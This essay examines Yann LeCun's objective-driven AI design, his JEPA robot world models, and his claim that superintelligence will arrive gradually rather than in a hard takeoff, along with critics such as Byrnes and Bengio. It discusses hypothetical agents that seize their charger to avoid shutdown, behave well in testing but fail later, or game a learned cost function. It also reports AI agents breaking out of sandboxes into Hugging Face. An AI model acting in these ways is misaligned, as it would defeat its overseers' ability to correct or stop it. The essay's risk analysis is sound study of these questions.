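# Yann LeCun, Meta and the claim that superintelligence will not arrive suddenly

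## LeCun's 2022 design for human-level AI

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist whose early work on neural networks for reading images underlies much of modern AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He is a professor at New York University, was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025, and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. Bengio and Hinton have both come to fear that AI could escape human control. LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced, largely because he doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly.

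Some people fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Some of them expect a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in hours to months, too fast for people to respond while it is happening. They usually expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still.

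The speed of AI progress matters because engineers make most machines safe by correcting them. When a valve fails, they find out why and make the next one better. This can work for AI if it improves over many years and the early mistakes come from systems that people can still switch off. After a hard takeoff, the first serious mistake might come from a system that nobody can switch off, so its designers would have had to get everything right beforehand.

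LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He holds that large language models (LLMs), which power today's chatbots and agents and are first trained to predict the next piece of text, will not reach human-level AI by growing larger, and that researchers still have to invent a system that will. He avoids the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) because, as he said in a February 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, human intelligence is itself "quite specialized". He published a design for human-level AI in June 2022, and his views on safety rely heavily on it.

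### Six modules and one planning cycle

LeCun (2022) set out the design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a way to combine ideas, almost all of which he credited to others, and claimed priority for none of them. He began by asking why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of data and millions of simulated trials and still drive less reliably. His explanation is that the teenager already has a world model, an internal means of predicting what state the world will be in after a given action. With such a model, a driver can predict that taking a bend too fast will end badly without having to skid off the road first.

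His design has six modules. Perception turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the current state of the world. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions. The actor proposes those sequences. The cost module computes a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort" in any state, real or predicted. Short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator adjusts the other five modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals.

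The cost module has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and learning cannot change. LeCun's examples of what could raise it include overheating, low battery and, for social behaviour, the pain of people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the company's summary of the design, adds wasting energy. The second part is the critic, a network that learns to predict the intrinsic cost. It retrieves a past state from memory, predicts the cost that followed some time later, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. With a reasonably accurate critic, the agent can judge a plan without simulating its consequences to the end.

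When the agent plans, it runs through this cycle:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that the sequence would produce.
4. The cost module rates each predicted state and adds up the ratings.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it stops falling.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest.
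7. Memory stores the states and their costs, and the cycle starts again from the new state.

As a formula, the agent looks for the actions that give

$$\min_{a[0],\dots,a[T-1]} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]), \qquad s[t+1]=\mathrm{Pred}(s[t],a[t]), \qquad C(s)=IC(s)+TC(s)$$

Here Pred is the world model, IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic. IC and TC are each a weighted sum of terms, one per drive or subgoal. Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's agent learns the world model and the critic from experience, whereas an engineer would traditionally write the equations by hand.

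Planning like this is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with, so LeCun added a shortcut. A second network, the policy, learns to imitate the plans that the full cycle produces. It can then act directly from perception, as a practised driver changes gear without thinking. LeCun calls the shortcut Mode-1 and the full cycle Mode-2.

### Why predict descriptions

Everything in the cycle depends on the world model, and LeCun regarded designing and training one as "the main obstacles towards real progress in AI over the next decades". The obvious approach, training a network on a great deal of video to predict every pixel of the next frames, uses most of the network's resources on detail that doesn't matter. Most of what fills a frame is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as leaves in the wind, ripples on a pond or the texture of a carpet.

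LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take a clip x of a car approaching a fork, and a clip y from a few seconds later. One encoder network turns x into an abstract description, a list of numbers that might capture the car's position, heading and speed and omit the trees. Another does the same for y. A predictor then tries to get from the first description to the second, and its error is

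$$E(x,y,z) = D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z)\big)$$

where s_x and s_y are the two descriptions and D measures the distance between them. The extra variable z stands for whatever the past cannot settle, in this case whether the car goes left or right.

If both encoders give the same description for every clip, the error is zero but the network has learned nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. To prevent it, LeCun proposes training for three goals at once. Each description should carry as much information as possible about its clip, the second description should be easy to predict from the first, and z should carry as little information as possible, because otherwise it could supply the answer.

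He also proposed stacking JEPAs, so that a lower one would predict the next few seconds in detail and a higher one would predict the next hour in outline. The goal "get to work" would break down into catching a train, then into leaving the house, and so on down to muscle movements, with each level setting conditions for the level below to meet. LeCun wrote that he did not know whether a stacked JEPA could learn such a hierarchy from video, and he called the configurator, the module that must find the subgoals, "the most mysterious" part of the proposal.

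### Guardrails, and a robot with a kettle

By July 2023, in slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) was calling the design objective-driven AI, and he has since presented it as an answer to worries about safety. An LLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. Its developers train it further on examples of good answers to make it behave, but an unusual request can always fall outside what the examples covered. An objective-driven system searches for an action that minimises an objective, and its designers can put a guardrail into that objective. The guardrail then applies to every plan the system considers, whatever the user has asked for. LeCun therefore calls such a system controllable, and says that an LLM is not.

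In a hypothetical example, a household robot has to carry a full kettle to the living room. The kitchen route takes four steps and the hallway route takes seven, and each step has a cost of 1. A child is playing in the kitchen, and one of the four steps would bring the kettle within half a metre of her. The designers add a guardrail term, multiplied by a weight, that equals 1 for any predicted state in which hot liquid is within half a metre of a person.

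| Setting | Kitchen route | Hallway route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 4 | 7 | kitchen |
| Guardrail, weight 10 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 7 | hallway |
| Guardrail, weight 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 7 | kitchen |
| Weight 10, but the world model has the child staying on the far rug | 4 + 0 = 4 | 7 | kitchen |

With a weight of 10, the guardrail stops the robot from walking past the child. With a weight of 2, the robot walks past the child anyway because saving three steps counts for more. In the last row, the weight is high enough but the prediction is wrong, so the guardrail has no effect. Even a weight of a million would not help, because it would be multiplied by zero.

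Better handling of uncertainty helps somewhat. In LeCun's paper, the world model produces several possible futures, and the planner can minimise the average cost over them. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that the child wanders over. The kitchen route then has an average cost of 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5, still less than 7, and the weight would have to exceed 30 to change the choice. Designers could instead ban any plan with a predicted risk, however small, but then the robot could never carry a hot drink through an occupied house.

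The guardrails in the 2022 design are less solid than they sound because the configurator sets the weights on the cost terms, including the hard-wired ones. LeCun warned that anything more elaborate than adjusting weights could make the agent's drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. But adjusting a weight is enough to produce the case in row three of the table.

The other weak point is Mode-1, the shortcut in which the policy acts without computing the cost, so the guardrails apply directly only to actions that the agent has planned. A policy that learned by imitating cautious plans will presumably be cautious in familiar kitchens, but in an unfamiliar one it has to generalise from examples, which is what LeCun criticises LLMs for doing.

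### Who writes the cost?

So far the example has assumed that the designers know which term to write. It is easy to write one for "hot liquid within half a metre of a person" but hard to write one for "do what the household would want". Readers of the paper on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, focused on this problem. Steven Byrnes (2023) argued the point at length in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motives, and he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like, so his disagreement is narrow. He thinks nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost.

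Byrnes began with the drives that LeCun did name. If a capable agent has a cost for low battery, and its world model predicts that people might decline to recharge it, its lowest-cost plans will include ones in which it controls the charger. Curiosity and the avoidance of pain also give the agent reasons to seek control. Removing those three drives would not be enough, Byrnes argued, because almost any goal, even designing a better solar cell, is easier to reach for an agent that has resources and that no one can switch off.

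LeCun's list also has friendlier drives, such as a low cost for seeing joy in nearby people, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. In Byrnes's attempt to fill in the details, people would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether anyone nearby looks happy, is in pain or is praising the robot. A network would learn to reproduce the scores, and the designers would freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent that strapped people into beds on a permanent heroin drip, where they thanked it deliriously, would get a nearly perfect score, because it would have company, joy and praise, and no one would be in pain.

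Byrnes worried that the scoring network and the critic would both have to score situations unlike any they had learned from, while the planner searched for whatever got the lowest cost. He did not predict heroin in particular, but if either network has a blind spot, the search will tend to find it. The kettle robot came across its one bad prediction by accident. A stronger planner, choosing among far more plans, would run into such errors much more often, because it selects for errors that make a plan's cost look low.

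One commenter correctly objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes the world model's descriptions as input, not raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the scoring problem less severe. But it also means that people would have to label internal states whose meaning they cannot read, and those states would keep shifting as the world model learned, while the intrinsic cost is supposed never to change. Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections, implying that the original design does not.

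In talks and interviews, LeCun says that engineers will get guardrails right by trial and refinement, as they did with turbojets. Engineers built jet engines without first proving a general theory of how to make them safe. They learned from failures and improved the engines for decades, until twin-engine planes could routinely carry passengers across oceans. He expects machines roughly as intelligent as a cat long before any as intelligent as a person, which would give engineers time to practise.

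This is a sound account of how engineering works, but it depends on early failures being visible and survivable. Unlike a cracked turbine blade, Byrnes's agent could deliberately behave well in testing and fail later, since it might cooperate only for as long as that served its ends. Byrnes would also have researchers find a good cost function before building the rest of the system. He accepts that one probably exists, since people have something like it in their heads and are sometimes kind. But if researchers leave it until later, they may learn how to build capable agents without learning how to make them decent. Whether LeCun or Byrnes is right depends largely on how gradual the rest of the progress will be.

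### What researchers have built

LeCun's group at Meta published the first serious test of the planning idea on robots in June 2025. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict descriptions of the missing parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a small world model on top of it, using under 62 hours of robot-arm video from a public dataset. This video had no labels for which task the arm was attempting or whether it had succeeded.

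The researchers tested the trained model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The robot gets a picture of the goal, samples several hundred candidate actions, and predicts the description that each would lead to. It refines the candidates whose predictions come closest to the description of the goal picture, carries out the best one and looks again. In ten trials per object in each laboratory, it picked up a cup and put it in place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. When the task was only to grasp the object, it succeeded 65% of the time with the cup and 25% with the box. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, succeeded at most 15% of the time on each of these tasks.

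The same paper has the most direct evidence for predicting descriptions instead of pixels. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, a video-generating model, to plan actions for the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. The comparison favours LeCun, but it was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and a team devoted to that approach might have got better results.

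In the Cosmos comparison, both systems planned only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three pictures in order (object in the gripper, object near the target, object in place), and the software moved from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers were therefore doing the job that LeCun's design gives to the configurator. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

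Meta's follow-up removed the intermediate pictures. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a world model with 8 billion parameters, up from 300 million in the 2025 system, on 6,692 hours of robot action from 12 kinds of robot. Their paper, *RoboJEPA*, was published in October 2026, and LeCun was not an author. Given one picture of the final state, the model grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is well below the previous year's 80% and 65%, but this version of the task was much harder. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a model that takes written instructions and learned from demonstrations. It scored 53% on pick-and-place and 0% on lifting, but the results are not directly comparable because the two systems were trained differently and receive their goals in different ways.

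Their scaling result may be more interesting. Prediction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power, and skills appeared in a regular order, from moving the arm to holding an object, then going around an obstacle, and then pushing something to a target. The curve was also flattening. They concluded that their models had nearly exhausted the data, and that further progress would probably require more varied robot experience, not just bigger networks.

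Benchmark scores are higher. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) scored 100% on Cube and 90% on PushT, two simple tasks, and cut planning time to about a hundredth of a second. In *Slot-JEPA*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to Meta's 2025 encoder, and had the model describe a scene as a handful of moving objects. They found that this improved planning in six flat test environments and on four robot-arm tasks.

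All this work concerns perception, the world model and the search for actions, and researchers have barely started on the cost module. In both Meta systems, the planner minimises only the distance between the predicted description and the description of the goal picture. It has no intrinsic drives, critic or guardrail. Wen and colleagues do make the distance account for obstacles in some of their flat test environments, so a plan that goes through a wall is penalised.

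## The argument that human-level AI will not be an event, 2023 to 2026

LeCun made his case for gradual progress most fully in two interviews in early 2024, with TIME on 26 January and with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March, while he was still at Meta. Speaking to Fridman about human-level AI, he said "it's not going to be an event" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He was answering people who fear that AI will escape human control. He said they imagine that somebody will discover the secret of intelligence, turn on a machine and find that it is superintelligent, before anyone has had an earlier version to learn from.

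### How the argument runs

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that LLMs had these only in a very primitive form, if at all. He treats each as a separate research problem, and getting them to work together as another. In planning, for example, engineers could make a robot dog plan at two levels, with one program choosing a path to the kitchen and another moving the legs, but they had to design both levels by hand. Nobody had demonstrated a machine that learned the levels for itself.

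LeCun expects the first machines that can understand their surroundings, remember and plan to be weak, perhaps only about as clever as a cat. In December 2023 he told CNBC, in remarks summarised by OODA Loop, that cat-level or dog-level AI would probably arrive years before human-level AI. Engineers would use these early machines to practise making guardrails.

LeCun also denies that intelligence is a single scale. He calls it a collection of skills and the ability to learn new ones, and points out that an orangutan is better than a person at surviving in a forest. If so, AI would overtake people at different tasks at different times, and there would be no single day on which it became smarter than people. LeCun doesn't hold to this strictly, since his term "cat-level" implies a scale. But he only needs the weaker claim that skills improve at different rates.

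LeCun also says breakthroughs spread within months, because researchers change employers and because knowing that something is possible gives other people a reason to work on it. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says others reproduced within three months without detailed information. He argues that if nobody gets far ahead, a rogue system would face other systems as capable as itself, or, as he put it, "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He also says an AI built by a hostile government to manipulate voters would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would treat it like spam.

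TIME's interviewer objected that police forces work because they have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were freely available. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons, and the interviewer asked whether that was going well. LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the police would win.

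### Three claims in one phrase

When LeCun says human-level AI will be "not an event", he means that nobody will simply switch on a superintelligence, that progress will be slow, and that no builder will gain a decisive lead.

There is good reason to doubt that human-level AI will be switched on at a single moment, since engineers develop complicated machines in versions and AI companies do the same. But few of LeCun's opponents need such a moment for their arguments. A takeoff can last for months and pass through many versions and still count as hard if people can't respond in time.

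LeCun expected progress to be slow because of the missing abilities and because researchers would discover some problems only when they tried to combine them. He said people had been claiming for 12 to 15 years that AGI was imminent and had always been wrong. He also thought that matching a brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million of the graphics chips then in use, and that hardware might take a couple of decades to close the gap.

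Many researchers agreed with LeCun that current approaches were missing something. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is decent evidence that his doubts about LLMs were mainstream at the time, but not about how fast AI would progress once somebody found a better approach. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

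LeCun argues that nobody will get far ahead because ideas spread quickly. He presents this as a separate reason for calm, but it depends on progress being slow. Suppose a cat-level machine is ten modest improvements away from superintelligence, engineers need six months to trace and fix a serious fault, and rivals need three months to copy each improvement.

| Time per improvement | Whole climb | Improvements made while engineers fix one fault | Front-runner's lead |
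|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | fewer than 1 | a small fraction of one improvement |
| 3 weeks | 30 weeks | almost 9 | about 4 improvements |

Neither row contains an event. In the first, engineers can correct every fault before the next improvement arrives, and the leader is barely ahead of its rivals. In the second, they notice a fault in week 6, after the second improvement, and finish the fix in week 32, two weeks after the machine has become superintelligent. The rivals copy as quickly as in the first row, but they and the AI police are now four improvements behind.

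Fridman came close to raising this when he summed up LeCun's view, saying that gradual development "might be rapid" but that people would still be able to respond. LeCun went on to the example of hostile propaganda and didn't say how fast development could be before people could no longer respond.

A laboratory that copies a rival's design may also copy its faults, and ten systems with the same faulty guardrail can't be relied on to police one another. LeCun assumes that at least some builders will make safe, controllable systems, which is what his critics doubt.

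In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what people asked of them, called such incidents totally preventable, and blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents. The break-in fits his expectation that serious failures will come while people can still correct them. But one of the richest AI companies in the world failed to prevent it, so it doesn't justify having no concerns.

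### Above human level

The biggest gap in the argument is that it stops at human-level AI. The abilities AI still lacks are a good reason to think that human-level AI will come late, but not that the step from there to superintelligence will be slow, because by then AI will have every ability on LeCun's list.

The gaps in LLMs' abilities might even make the step to human-level AI faster. An LLM already has far more knowledge than any person, so if poor planning is what holds it back, fixing the planning would suddenly let it use all of that knowledge. LeCun expects cat-level machines followed by slightly cleverer ones, which assumes that all abilities grow together from a low level. But LLMs have developed unevenly, passing the bar exam before any robot could clear a dinner table, as LeCun often points out.

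LeCun could reply with a point he made to Fridman when discussing weapons, that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before one worked. A superintelligent engineer would presumably destroy fewer engines, but it would still have to wait for the tests. The same delay would slow an AI that had to learn from the physical world. It would matter less for recursive self-improvement, since most AI research happens on computers, where experiments take time and electricity but rarely destroy equipment.

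### What a four-year-old has seen

In both interviews, LeCun used a calculation to show that text alone can't produce human-level AI. He said that an LLM typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, of about two bytes each. That comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second. The child's total is therefore

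$$16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h} \times 2\times 10^{7}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2\times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

or some 58 times as much as the text. TIME's transcript has "60,000 hours" at one point in the sum. This must be a slip, because it would make the child's total more than 200 times the text, and LeCun went on to give a total of 10¹⁵ bytes and a ratio of 50.

The calculation shows that a small child's eyes deliver more raw data than all the text used to train an LLM, but not how much the child learns from it. Most of what people see at any moment is the same as what they saw a moment before. If only one byte in 58 were new, the child's advantage would disappear, and ordinary video compression shrinks raw footage by more than a factor of 58. The comparison with video is rough, because the retina removes some of this repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve.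 Still, LeCun himself argues for JEPA on the grounds that most of the detail in a video is irrelevant, yet his calculation includes all the visual data.

Both interviewers objected that text is much denser than visual data. TIME's interviewer pointed out that text holds the recorded history of human knowledge, whereas a toddler's visual data hold basic facts about space and objects. LeCun answered that most human knowledge isn't in text, because people acquire it as babies, before they can speak. He may be right, but counting bytes can't settle what knowledge consists of. A child blind from birth gets almost none of the visual data and still grows up to be an intelligent adult.

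Meta's V-JEPA 2 also makes the calculation look less important. It was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it is nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old. LeCun could fairly say that this shows the need for better methods. But if methods are what's missing, slow progress seems unlikely, because whoever finds the right one can immediately apply it to the plentiful video that already exists.

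### His forecasts

In June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, but that this would take years if not decades (Digital Trends, *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). The same month, he predicted that LLMs would be a passing fad (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). In March 2024, he told Fridman that getting all the missing abilities to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

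In 2025 LeCun began to estimate how long the steps towards human-level AI would take. At an Nvidia conference in March, he said that researchers might get his kind of system working on a small scale within three to five years, and would then have to scale it up to human level. On a panel in November, he allowed that the next five to ten years might bring significant progress towards a new paradigm. In Seoul in October 2026, he said there was still "a huge gap to fill" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

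These forecasts don't clearly get shorter. "Years if not decades" is too vague to compare. A small working system by 2028 or 2030 leaves several years for scaling before 2034, so it is compatible with what he told Fridman. Many other people in AI have brought their forecasts forward since 2023, while LeCun has mostly kept his the same. His least accurate prediction so far is the one about LLMs, which are still the basis of the leading chatbots and agents three and a half years later.

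### The test in mathematics

LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that LLMs "can't really reason" and could plan only things they had been trained on. He also said that the systems of the time couldn't invent new things. He told Fridman that they "certainly can't plan". Mathematics severely tested these claims in 2026, because a proof of an open problem can't be copied from the training data.

In May, AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was in Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that large structures can't avoid, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Gowers noted that LLMs could find difficult proofs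 as well as counterexamples. He didn't think they were better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if they were, they work so fast that they would have produced a flood of results.

Results then came faster. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 had been about 5%, and Epoch AI now declared it saturated. OpenAI also released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of further solutions in October.

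On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

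Alpöge contributed a great deal to this. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the AI for months, and argues that the result doesn't mean AGI has arrived. De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no insight. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports the claim that LLMs can't reason. Millions of lines of valid argument aren't recall just because a human guided the work, and a proof can be valid without giving people insight.

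LeCun's better defence is that he was talking about the LLMs of 2024. He told Fridman that "the type of LLMs that we are working with today" would not acquire common sense about the physical world. A system that proposes a proof step, has Lean check it and tries again if it fails also works a little like the planning cycle in his 2022 design, with Lean in place of the cost module. But he had presented LLMs as a dead end for reasoning, and he was wrong about that in mathematics.

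The timing also shows how gradual progress can surprise people. Mathematicians had watched AI improve all year, but the proof still came about nine years before forecasters expected it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

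LeCun had by then narrowed his position. In Seoul on 12 October, five weeks before the Riemann announcement, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also reports him repeating his view that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), an account of the event by the Chinese finance site 金融界, he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams. But he said robots still struggle with household chores that a 10-year-old can do without training.

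According to Nam, LeCun's explanation is that LLMs do well with predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, while most information about the real world is much less predictable. But "predictable" is a poor description of a proof that mathematicians failed to find for 167 years. His explanation is stronger if he means that mathematics has fixed rules and that a computer can check the answer. Robots don't have these advantages, and the 2026 results don't refute what he says about them.

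The exception is a problem for his claim about speed because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. An AI that is superb at both but can't load a dishwasher might still speed up the development of its successors. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion from the Riemann proof, arguing that the same methods should work on anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. How much they would speed up AI research depends on how much of it a computer can check. A computer can check in seconds whether new code runs faster, but it can't determine in advance which idea deserves a month on an expensive cluster. Choosing that idea is closer to the kind of judgement that LeCun thinks LLMs lack.

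## The debates with Yudkowsky and Bengio, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter about whether AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity. LeCun called the hard takeoff scenario "utterly impossible" and thought it irresponsible to alarm the public with it. He accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for Facebook, which had contributed to much teenage depression.

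LeCun and Yudkowsky also argued about corporations. LeCun said that society already lives with entities more capable than any one person, and controls them through corporate law. Yudkowsky doubted that companies are superhuman in the way that matters. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the 20th century. He granted that a crowd with spears will beat one person with a spear, but pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a crowd led by four grandmasters.

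One reader objected that most economic work is more like the battle than the chess game, since more people can do more things at once. That seems right for building cars but wrong for finding legal loopholes, where a company does about as well as its best lawyer. The history of corporate law doesn't help LeCun much either. Legislators worked it out over centuries, after failures such as the East India Company, which raised armies and ruled a large share of the world's population. LeCun could say he has exactly this kind of trial and refinement in mind, but that reply works only if AI develops slowly enough to allow it.

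LeCun also wrote that AI systems would take over only if they were specifically designed to, and that engineers would obviously design them not to. He thought the worst that could happen was that nobody would find a good way to make them safe, and so nobody would deploy them. This assumes that builders will recognise an unsafe system before deploying it, and will hold back even if their competitors don't.

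A commenter on LessWrong took a position between the two men. The commenter thought the fastest takeoffs were unlikely, but that calling even those "utterly impossible" was too strong. LeCun's talk of adapting along the way also seemed to rule out takeoffs lasting months, which the commenter gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the definition. The commenter thought experts should focus on how much warning people would get and whether a company like Meta would really stop if it couldn't make its AI safe.

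That estimate is a bigger problem for LeCun than Yudkowsky's scenario. LeCun may well be right that no AI will become superintelligent in an afternoon, but his reassurance holds only if a takeoff over months is also very unlikely. A one-in-ten chance of having no time to correct mistakes would be reason enough to prepare.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun debated Bengio on stage two months later, on 22 June 2023. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns about AI risk. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist sceptical of claims that human-level AI is near.

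A table in von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) shows that LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible, but said that important elements were still missing and that people would keep it docile. Mitchell expected AI to stay below human level for a long time, and thought that a superintelligent machine would be smart enough to understand what people really wanted from it.

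LeCun put the chance of AI wiping out humanity about as low as the chance of an asteroid doing so. Tegmark put the chance at 1 in 100 million for an asteroid and more than 10% for AI. Bengio thought superhuman AI might be 5 to 20 years away, and said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how distant it was. He also cited a range of 10% to 50%, which von Wendt at first took for the probability of catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in a comment, explaining that the range was for superhuman AI arriving at all and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

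Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt's post gives an early result of 61% to 39%, but a commenter there cited a final count of 64% to 36% from the updated debate page. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the winner is the side that gains support.

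A three-point change means very little when nobody knows how many people answered the email. Suppose 1,000 people attended, split 67% to 33%, and none of them changed their mind. If 50% of the supporters and 57% of the opponents replied, the count would be 335 to 188, or 64% to 36%. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change, and many more people may have switched in both directions. The vote does show that most of the people interested enough to attend took the threat seriously both before and after hearing LeCun. That doesn't mean they were right, and nobody asked them how suddenly they thought superintelligence would arrive.

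### Where the two sides missed each other

Byrnes, who had criticised LeCun's cost module, supported the motion but thought much of the debate was at cross purposes. In *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), he noted that the motion mentioned neither a date nor LLMs, yet all four speakers spent time on how soon dangerous AI would come and whether LLMs would lead to it. A danger that arrives slowly still has to be dealt with, although people have more time to do so. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat.

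LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this disagreement to one about fire. Fires rarely spread through whole cities, but only because cities have fire departments and fire codes, so one person can call fire a grave threat and another a minor one while agreeing on the facts. He also complained that the speakers kept moving from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Byrnes himself considered the risk very serious but weakly opposed a proposed ban on large training runs.

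Byrnes replied to Mitchell that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, as some human sociopaths do. He thought his main disagreement with LeCun was the technical one over the cost module. If LeCun changed his mind about that, Byrnes expected many of LeCun's other arguments to fail too, including the one that good AI will police bad AI.

Byrnes may be underrating the importance of speed here. It would be a serious problem only if LeCun were wrong about both his first design and the pace of progress.

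### Bengio's written replies

Bengio set out his side at length in two essays. In the first, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a dialogue with a sceptic, he proposed estimating the danger as a product of several probabilities, averaged over the values different experts would give. This makes LeCun's asteroid comparison much harder to defend as a guide for policy. If half the experts say one in a million and half say 10%, the average is still about 5%, and it is tiny only if almost all of them agree with LeCun.

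The second essay, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), came after a year of debates, many of them with LeCun, whom Bengio calls a friend. It sorts the sceptics by argument instead of by name, but several of the arguments are LeCun's.

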